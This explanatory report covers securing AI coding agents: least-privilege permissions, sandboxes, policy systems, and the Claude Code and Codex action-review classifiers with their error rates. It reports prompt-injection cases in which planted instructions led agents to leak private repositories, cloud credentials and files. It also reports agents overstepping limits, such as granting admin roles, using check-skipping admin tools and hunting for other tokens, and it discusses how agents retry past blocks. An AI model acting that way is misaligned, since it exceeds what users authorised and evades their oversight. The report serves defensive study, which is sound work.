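Uber told investigators that it had added this step because the software sometimes raised false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in such situations. Yet according to the final report, the car gave the operator no signal when the one-second period began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax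 Attitude* incorrectly says that it did.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision, and action suppression begins |
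| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The one-second delay was only part of the problem. The software was also designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, and by this point it could not. Another limit controlled how quickly braking could increase, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up when only 1.2 remained. Removing the delay alone would have made the alert and the gentle slowdown start one second earlier. The more serious failure was that the software had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting her path.

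Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both detect pedestrians and might have helped. Uber had the car turn them off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

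The NTSB accepted that a short delay such as action suppression may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to produce false alarms, but it objected that Uber had removed several layers of protection at once. The factory braking was off, Uber's own software would not brake hard just to soften an impact, and a few months earlier the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was the last safeguard, and was streaming a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak safety practices as contributing factors.

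Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with several changes:

- The software no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of a collision.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes.
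- The software kept its record of an object's movement when the classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera system checked whether the one in the driver's seat was watching the road.
- Tests took place only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. It had changed the software, the route and the speed together, so nobody can tell which change kept false alarms from increasing.

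### From braking to permissions

When a safety system responds too often, Uber's engineers and a rule maintainer both weaken the response and rely on another safeguard to catch the real cases. In Tempe, that safeguard was a person watching for rare failures, which people do badly. A company that excludes its agent from a detection rule may likewise be relying on developers to read permission prompts, but many of those developers have approved the commands in advance.

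After the crash, Uber restored the emergency response and put tighter limits on where and how fast the car could drive, much as a company might keep its alert and take away an agent's access to saved logins. Uber had previously dealt with the conflict with Volvo's system by switching one system off, but it now changed the radar frequency so that both could run.

The comparison fails because the false alarms are of different kinds. Uber's software detected hazards that were not there, so better software could reduce its false alarms. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The gstack alert is a benign positive, so a more accurate rule would still raise it.

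Uber also controlled both the alarm and the car, so it could lower the car's top speed itself, whereas the maintainer of a detection rule usually has to ask another team or company to restrict an agent. Nobody in Tempe was trying to exploit the suppression, but an attacker who knows about an exclusion can look for ways to use it, and anyone can read the exclusions in public rules.

### Harm after a silenced alert

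There appears to be no public account of someone silencing an alert about an AI agent and the agent then causing harm that the alert would have revealed. The closest recent incident is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. He also says an overly broad permission to deploy software helped make the theft possible.

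The Binance case supports the concern about hijacked AI tools and excessive permissions, but the article does not mention a silenced alert. Segal adds that the rest of the attack used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and a malicious file, and needed no AI. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but we can't tell from that total whether anyone had switched off a warning beforehand.

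The lack of a known case of harm from silenced alerts is weak evidence that they are harmless. Companies rarely publish their detection rules, let alone the exclusions in them. An attack that falls within an exclusion produces no alert from that rule, so investigators have to discover it some other way and then work out that the rule would have caught it without the exclusion.

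## Narrowing what the agent is allowed to do

Silencing an alert doesn't change what the agent can do. To keep the alert but stop it firing on harmless actions, a company has to narrow the agent's access, which can be too broad in several ways at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent connected to GitHub, where developers store projects in repositories. An older type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. But to summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

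The extra access is dangerous because strangers can write on public repositories. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented this.

### Five levels of access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes five levels at which a company can apply least privilege. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the request for a summary of issues.

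| Level | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Two reading tools instead of about 40 |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No more calls to GitHub once the agent has the issues |
| Argument | What the tool may act on | Only the named repository |
| Data | How much the tool returns to the model | The text of the issues, without email addresses |
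| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that sorts the issues gets their text but no access to GitHub |

Many products only limit which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they did this but, by default, did not check whether each call was authorised. A short list of tools gives little protection if one of them is a shell, as in the gstack cookie skill.

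Limits on a tool's arguments are often missing too. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, criticises OAuth, a common system for giving one application access to an account in another. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, OAuth lets the agent make transfers in general, rather than only that one. At the data level, returning less text to the agent leaves an attacker less to steal and fewer places to hide instructions.

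A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of a task. Surapani and colleagues describe how it can get too much authority. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The credential is valid, so the payment service makes the payment.

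CapScope, a system for coding agents presented in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), guards against this by setting a limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository, since that text could come from an attacker. Sub-agents can only receive permissions within that limit.

Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) points out that one agent may write a file that another acts on, or approve access that it does not have itself. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would therefore forbid a single session from combining three things: text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or make changes. The ban would still apply after the agent gave up access to the data, because the data might remain in its context.

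### Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

Instructions alone do not restrict an agent, so something outside the model has to enforce these limits.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that relies on the operating system. Commands can change files only in the project folder, and network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains. These limits also apply to any program a command starts. Both are necessary because without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's keys, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

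By default, the sandbox restricts writing but allows reading, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. An agent could therefore open the files where a browser stores its logins, unless someone has blocked those folders. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own files, avoids this problem. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared.

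Keeping credentials away from the agent is safer still. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however it reasons. The web version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox and gives the agent a limited one that is valid only for a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code to the right branch, then attaches the real credential.

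If the agent must hold a real credential, that credential should have narrow permissions and expire soon. GitHub can issue tokens that last one hour and work only for named repositories. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically. Surapani and colleagues caution that a time limit only roughly matches a task, because the token may outlast the work or expire in the middle of it. Microsoft (2026) adds that an agent needs its own organisation-managed identity, with limits based on its role.

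Network limits can stop a theft that the model doesn't detect. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so nothing about them looked like an attack. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the outside address and the credentials file would have prevented the theft.

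An allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, can also permit more than its author intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry instructions and the attacker's access key. In the demonstration, Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token, which in effect limits the arguments Claude can use as well as the destinations it can reach.

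### Policy systems

A policy system checks each tool call against written rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account. Once the agent has read the list and looked up the account name, the policy is:

```
allow  search_emails   if sender = "alice@gmail.com"
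                       and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow  read_emails     if recent = 20
allow  get_slack_info
allow  send_slack_msg  if to = "alice"
block  everything else
```

One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so if it obeys, the call fails whether or not the model noticed the trick.

The agent could not know at the start that it would need Slack, so the policy has to change during the task. Progent handles this in three steps:

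1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.
2. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, works out whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked.
3. A change that only narrows the policy takes effect at once, while one that widens it needs approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated tasks, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful on both benchmarks, and that only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

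*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that a model writing them must ignore hostile text. The solver partly addresses the second objection by stopping a deceived model from widening the policy unnoticed, but a careless approver could still accept the change.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimisation program rather than a language model to choose an agent's permissions. It takes the permission groups that services such as Gmail and Slack already define for OAuth and ranks them by how many tools each one unlocks. The program then picks the smallest set that covers the agent's plan, and the user approves any permissions the agent doesn't yet have. The user's real credentials stay outside the agent. When language models picked the permissions instead,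 commercial models found the best set 70% to 83% of the time and open ones only 20% to 34%.

MiniScope is only as precise as the groups it starts from. If the agent may send email, MiniScope will not stop a hijacked agent from sending another one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also questions whether a task always has a single least set of permissions. For example, an agent might find the date of a meeting by reading the user's calendar or email. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is less sensitive.

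Rules about tool calls work best when each tool does one clear thing, which is not true of a shell. In the gstack case, a policy system would have detected the command that imports cookies, but not the PowerShell process it started. The system could block the import by name, but the agent could reach the same service with its own script. For coding agents, operating system limits therefore matter more than rules about commands.

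### Redesigning the browser login

A company could let the gstack agent test pages behind a login without the decryption that triggered Creds_3b:

1. Remove the cookie-import skill from the agent's tools.
2. Give the agent a separate browser profile with no saved passwords or cookies.
3. Create a login for the task, on a test copy of the website that holds invented data. The agent signs in through the normal login page, and the account expires when the work is done.
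4. Block the agent's access to the user's credential store.
5. Allow network connections only to the test site and the few services the agent needs.

The fourth step is easy to overlook because a new profile changes which logins the agent uses without limiting which ones it can reach. An agent running under the user's account could still use the Data Protection API to decrypt the logins in the user's main profile. Running the agent under its own Windows account, without administrator rights, would prevent this.

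The agent no longer has a reason to decrypt saved logins, so the company can leave Creds_3b on without an exclusion. If the rule fires again, there are four likely explanations:

- Somebody has run the old skill, or started an agent outside the new setup.
- The test login failed and the agent went looking for another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens.
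- An attacker has hijacked the agent.
- An ordinary infostealer is running on the computer.

Only the last two explanations are attacks, so the alert still doesn't prove that one has happened. But each explanation gives an analyst something to fix, and real thefts make up a larger share of the alerts than before. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the test login gives access only to invented data.

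How the restriction is enforced also affects what the rule can detect. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their monitoring software could not see inside it. Anthropic answered that the virtual machine used to contain Claude also blocked the monitoring software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring. Creds_3b would miss an attempt to decrypt logins inside such a machine, though it would still protect the real browser outside. If the agent runs under a separate Windows account instead, the rule can still monitor it.

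The redesign does not suit every task. A fault may appear only in one customer's real account, or an outside service may not offer test logins. In those cases, the user could sign in by hand to only the site the task needs, using the agent's profile, and sign out afterwards. A hijacked agent could misuse that login until the user signed out, but it could not use the user's other logins.

### Relying on the model's restraint

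Leaving the agent's permissions broad would take less work than narrowing them, but it relies on the model to use only what it needs. In June 2026, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues) tested whether models do this, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to an ordinary tool returns a temporary error and a second call succeeds, while the powerful tools work on the first call. A model fails if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried every ordinary one.

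Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, failed 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed less than 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's failures followed tool errors. It chose a powerful tool at the start in five scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. In another example, the small model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a course. The enrolment service was briefly unavailable, so the model used an administrator's tool that skipped the usual checks.

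General safety training did not reliably help. Training two small models to refuse harmful requests lowered one model's failure rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised the other's from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to be careful when carrying out acceptable ones. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 27.0%.

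In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) added a label to every tool description showing how powerful the tool was, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They also tested an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. Qwen3.5-397B had the largest gain in tasks completed safely.

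| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, although retrying an ordinary one would have worked. Labels that gave response times instead did not reduce early use on any model, so the reduction came from the information about power rather than the extra text. Labels and instruction together worked best for most models. Even so, five of the eight models never completed more than a third of the scenarios without a powerful tool, whatever information they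 had.

The second column also shows that ToolPrivBench's score is lenient, since it doesn't count the use of a powerful tool after a model has tried all the ordinary ones. Kimi K2.5 failed only 18.0% of the scenarios by that score but used a powerful tool in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually stopped after three errors and reported them, which was safe but left about 80% of the tasks unfinished.

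The exact rates are uncertain because the tools are simulated and the errors affect only the ordinary tools. Llama-3.1-8B failed 55.9% of the scenarios in the original study but 12.9% in the October one. Newer models may also be more careful. But neither study included an attacker. A model's preference for modest tools offers little protection once someone has hijacked the model, so Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues describe labels as a complement to enforcement, not a substitute.

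In these scenarios, the ordinary tools were always sufficient, so removing the powerful ones would have prevented their use without making any task impossible. In practice, an agent that loses one tool may try another, because a refusal is also an obstacle to work around. ToolPrivBench did not test this because it left out permission errors, but Codex reacted to a blocked download by trying a different program. A company that narrows one permission therefore has to check what the agent could use instead.

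### The costs of restriction

Restricting an agent can reduce how often it interrupts people. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because the agent no longer has to ask before acting within the sandbox's limits. Fewer prompts should help people stay attentive, since testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Anthropic does not report how often the sandbox blocked legitimate commands.

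However, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A coding agent may need such access on its first task, for example to download a software package. The user can then approve one more domain, which takes some thought, or run the command outside the sandbox, which restores the broad access. Anthropic also lists two packages that Linux users must install before they can use the sandbox.

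Stronger isolation can cause more disruptive failures. At first, Claude Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so if the machine did not start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved out the local programs that connect Claude to other software, partly because some of them had to reach databases on the user's computer. Anthropic says the first change had little effect on security, but both changes loosened the isolation for practical reasons.

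Policy systems use little computing time. MiniScope slowed agents by at most 7%. The bigger problem is that these systems interrupt users with questions and refuse some legitimate actions. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of cases needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and they recommend measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Progent's results on usefulness come from benchmark tasks, which are tidier than everyday work.

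The hardest problem to avoid arises when nobody knows in advance what permissions a task will need. An agent that has summarised a repository's issues may next need permission to change code so it can fix a fault, and then need access to a different repository. If its permissions are narrow, it keeps asking for more, and users who want to get on with their work tend to approve broad increases and seldom trim them afterwards. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed, even though such workflows are far more predictable than an agent.

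Parkinson and colleagues propose in that paper that an agent start with a few permissions and borrow others for a limited time, such as an hour for reading or 20 minutes for writing. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and repeated requests would use more of it. In a simulated attack, a hijacked agent borrowed access to eight of the user's 48 private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget ran out. It could not publish what it had read, because the rules forbade combining strangers' text, sensitive data and a way to send data out. The simulation's settings were chosen for illustration, and it is still unclear how well the idea works in practice.

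Restricting an agent is most practical when it does the same work repeatedly, because someone can learn what the work requires and set the permissions once. Persistent alerts often come from this kind of work. For example, a team that imports cookies every week to test the same website knows which site the agent must reach and which login it needs, so using a test account would take little effort after the first week. The same restrictions would need constant adjustment for a developer whose agent does something different every day.

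## Having software review each action

A developer whose agent does something different every day may prefer to leave its access broad and have a second model judge each action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that this applies on every plan, and that a project's own settings file cannot start a session in bypass mode. This restriction helps because a stranger may have written the file.

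A second model that reviews each action can use information that older detection rules lack. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. Granting that role is legitimate when somebody has asked for it, so a rule that checks only the command could not have identified this one as wrong. Auto mode compared the command with the request and blocked it.

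### How auto mode decides

Each action goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code allows some actions without review. These include reading and searching files, commands that match a narrow standing approval, and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo through version control.
2. Other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project. In a fast stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
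3. If the fast stage flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again in a reasoning stage, where it works through the case before it decides.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

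The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could use them to justify a bad action, for instance by claiming the user had already approved it. It removes the results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier doesn't see the instruction, but it can still see that the agent is sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

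Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. With the explanations and results included, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

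A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. Auto mode also checks work that the agent hands to a sub-agent. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so almost any task would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover and the sub-agent's actions after it finishes.

Auto mode has more than 20 default rules for what to block, such as sending internal data outside, turning off logging or searching credential stores for usable tokens. A shorter list covers exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already names. A company can edit both lists and specify which services it trusts. The classifier also has instructions to interpret consent narrowly, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. By August, Anthropic had added a category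 of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants one of these must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic's March results show how the reasoning stage changed both kinds of error.

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
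| Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The fast stage alone would wrongly block 850 of 10,000 harmless actions, while the two stages together would block 40. Adding the reasoning stage raises the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate from about 11 to about 200, so a block is much stronger evidence of a real problem. But the reasoning stage examines only actions the fast stage has flagged, so it can release a dangerous action and can't catch one the fast stage missed.

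The 17% is uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger, such as a command that would overwrite a shared project's history, but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission for the overwrite. In other cases it gave too much weight to earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

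The limit on repeated blocks matters because an agent may keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is about 98%. Stopping after three blocks in a row reduces that to about 43%. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier may judge similar actions the same way, so these figures only illustrate the limit's effect.

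Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary overeager behaviour, so the 7% does not replace the 17%.

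The number of blocks is a poor measure of a classifier's success. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviews 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. False positives alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

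### Flagged sessions

Among the real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, severe unrequested harm was less common under auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). Severe meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which can distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 60 of which ended in serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 60. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if the systems also flagged sessions because of dangerous attempts that the classifier had blocked. Anthropic's announcement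 does not give the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

Manual approval would also look worse than it is if developers kept it for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. On the other hand, the comparison could understate auto mode's benefit, because auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more opportunities to cause harm in each session. Assigning similar tasks to the two modes at random would remove these problems.

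### OpenAI's version in Codex

Codex has a similar feature, but most of its actions run inside a sandbox without review, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. If Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox limits stay the same.

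Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer method | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. But the approval rate of about 99% measures convenience rather than accuracy, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. In synthetic tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It stopped 90.2% of injections when the tests also included deletions and data tampering, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

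The reviewer in Codex reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look things up itself. It may therefore be able to check where a job number came from, which Claude Code's classifier can't do. But the reviewer is also exposed to any hostile text in those results, a trade-off that OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved in opposite ways.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in a July test of prompt injections. The lab ran 72 scenarios ten times against each model.

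| | Successful attacks with automated review | Successful attacks with neither review nor sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero success rate for attacks on Claude is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had very little to prevent. Codex improved more, but review and the sandbox both contributed. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

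### Tests with ambiguous requests

In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for Claude Code, covering work such as cleaning up old files. Each request made the goal clear, but not which items the agent could change or how much risk it could take. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were in categories that auto mode allows without review. Among the actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that were acceptable.

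Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic sampled real sessions, while their own test used only requests designed to be ambiguous. Their result shows how auto mode performs when consent is hardest to judge, so it does not indicate how often auto mode fails in everyday use.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They recorded what the agents tried to do, then had each product's checker judge those actions again, with and without a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change.

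| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 42% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 29% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, each product's two error rates add up to slightly more than 100%. A checker that blocked actions at random would do about as well. Like detection rules, the checkers were limited because their records did not contain the information that separated the two groups. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved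 the action. After the researchers limited the request to the user's own files, the checker blocked the same action.

When nobody has stated a limit, people can disagree about whether an action is out of scope. An agent that is about to delete a colleague's files still has good reason to ask the user, who may know whether the deletion is allowed even when the checker cannot find out.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused every reasoning-stage review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks in another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

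Adding tool results helped only when the limits were stated. In a common test across ten model settings, adding them to the original requests changed the miss rate from 58% to 62%. With the limits stated, the miss rate was 9% without tool results and 2% with them. Tool results helped most when an agent cancelled a job by its number, because only an earlier lookup showed whose job it was. For those actions, they cut the miss rate from 60% to 4%. Claude Code withholds tool results from its classifier to keep hostile text out, so it loses this benefit.

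Codex also made a different mistake from the one Anthropic had found in Claude Code, whose typical error in March was to recognise the danger but misjudge consent. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer recognised that 30 medium-risk actions had little authorisation but approved 16 of them anyway, mostly because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

The checkers' decisions also varied. In three tests with identical requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. A conventional detection rule would have produced the same result each time.

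Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code completed 94% of the tasks correctly instead of 25%. However, the researchers took the sentence from the answer key, so it was always complete, while users' instructions will often be less precise. The out-of-scope actions also came from ordinary requests, not attacks. A hijacked agent might ignore a stated limit, so the checker would still have to enforce it.

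### Combining review with narrower access

The best argument for review is that nobody has to predict what a task will require. Unlike a sandbox, review needs no new setting for each new destination. The classifier also did not get worse as sessions went on, unlike Anthropic's paid testers. For someone who would otherwise use bypass mode, review is a clear improvement, even with a miss rate of 17%.

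The weakness is that a missed action can use all the access the agent has. The expected damage is roughly:

**number of dangerous attempts × miss rate × damage per missed attempt**

Review lowers the miss rate, while narrower permissions lower the damage. Suppose that an agent makes 100 dangerous attempts in a year, each of which would expose every login within its reach. Counting repeats, the number of exposed logins would be:

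| | 50 saved logins within reach | One test login within reach |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 5,000 | 100 |
| Review with a 17% miss rate | 850 | 17 |

With these invented figures, narrowing access does better because it puts 49 logins out of reach. At a 17% miss rate, review is the better single measure if narrowing would cut the damage less than about sixfold. That could easily be the case for an agent that has to change a live database, because it needs dangerous access to do the job. But mistakes there also do the most damage, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

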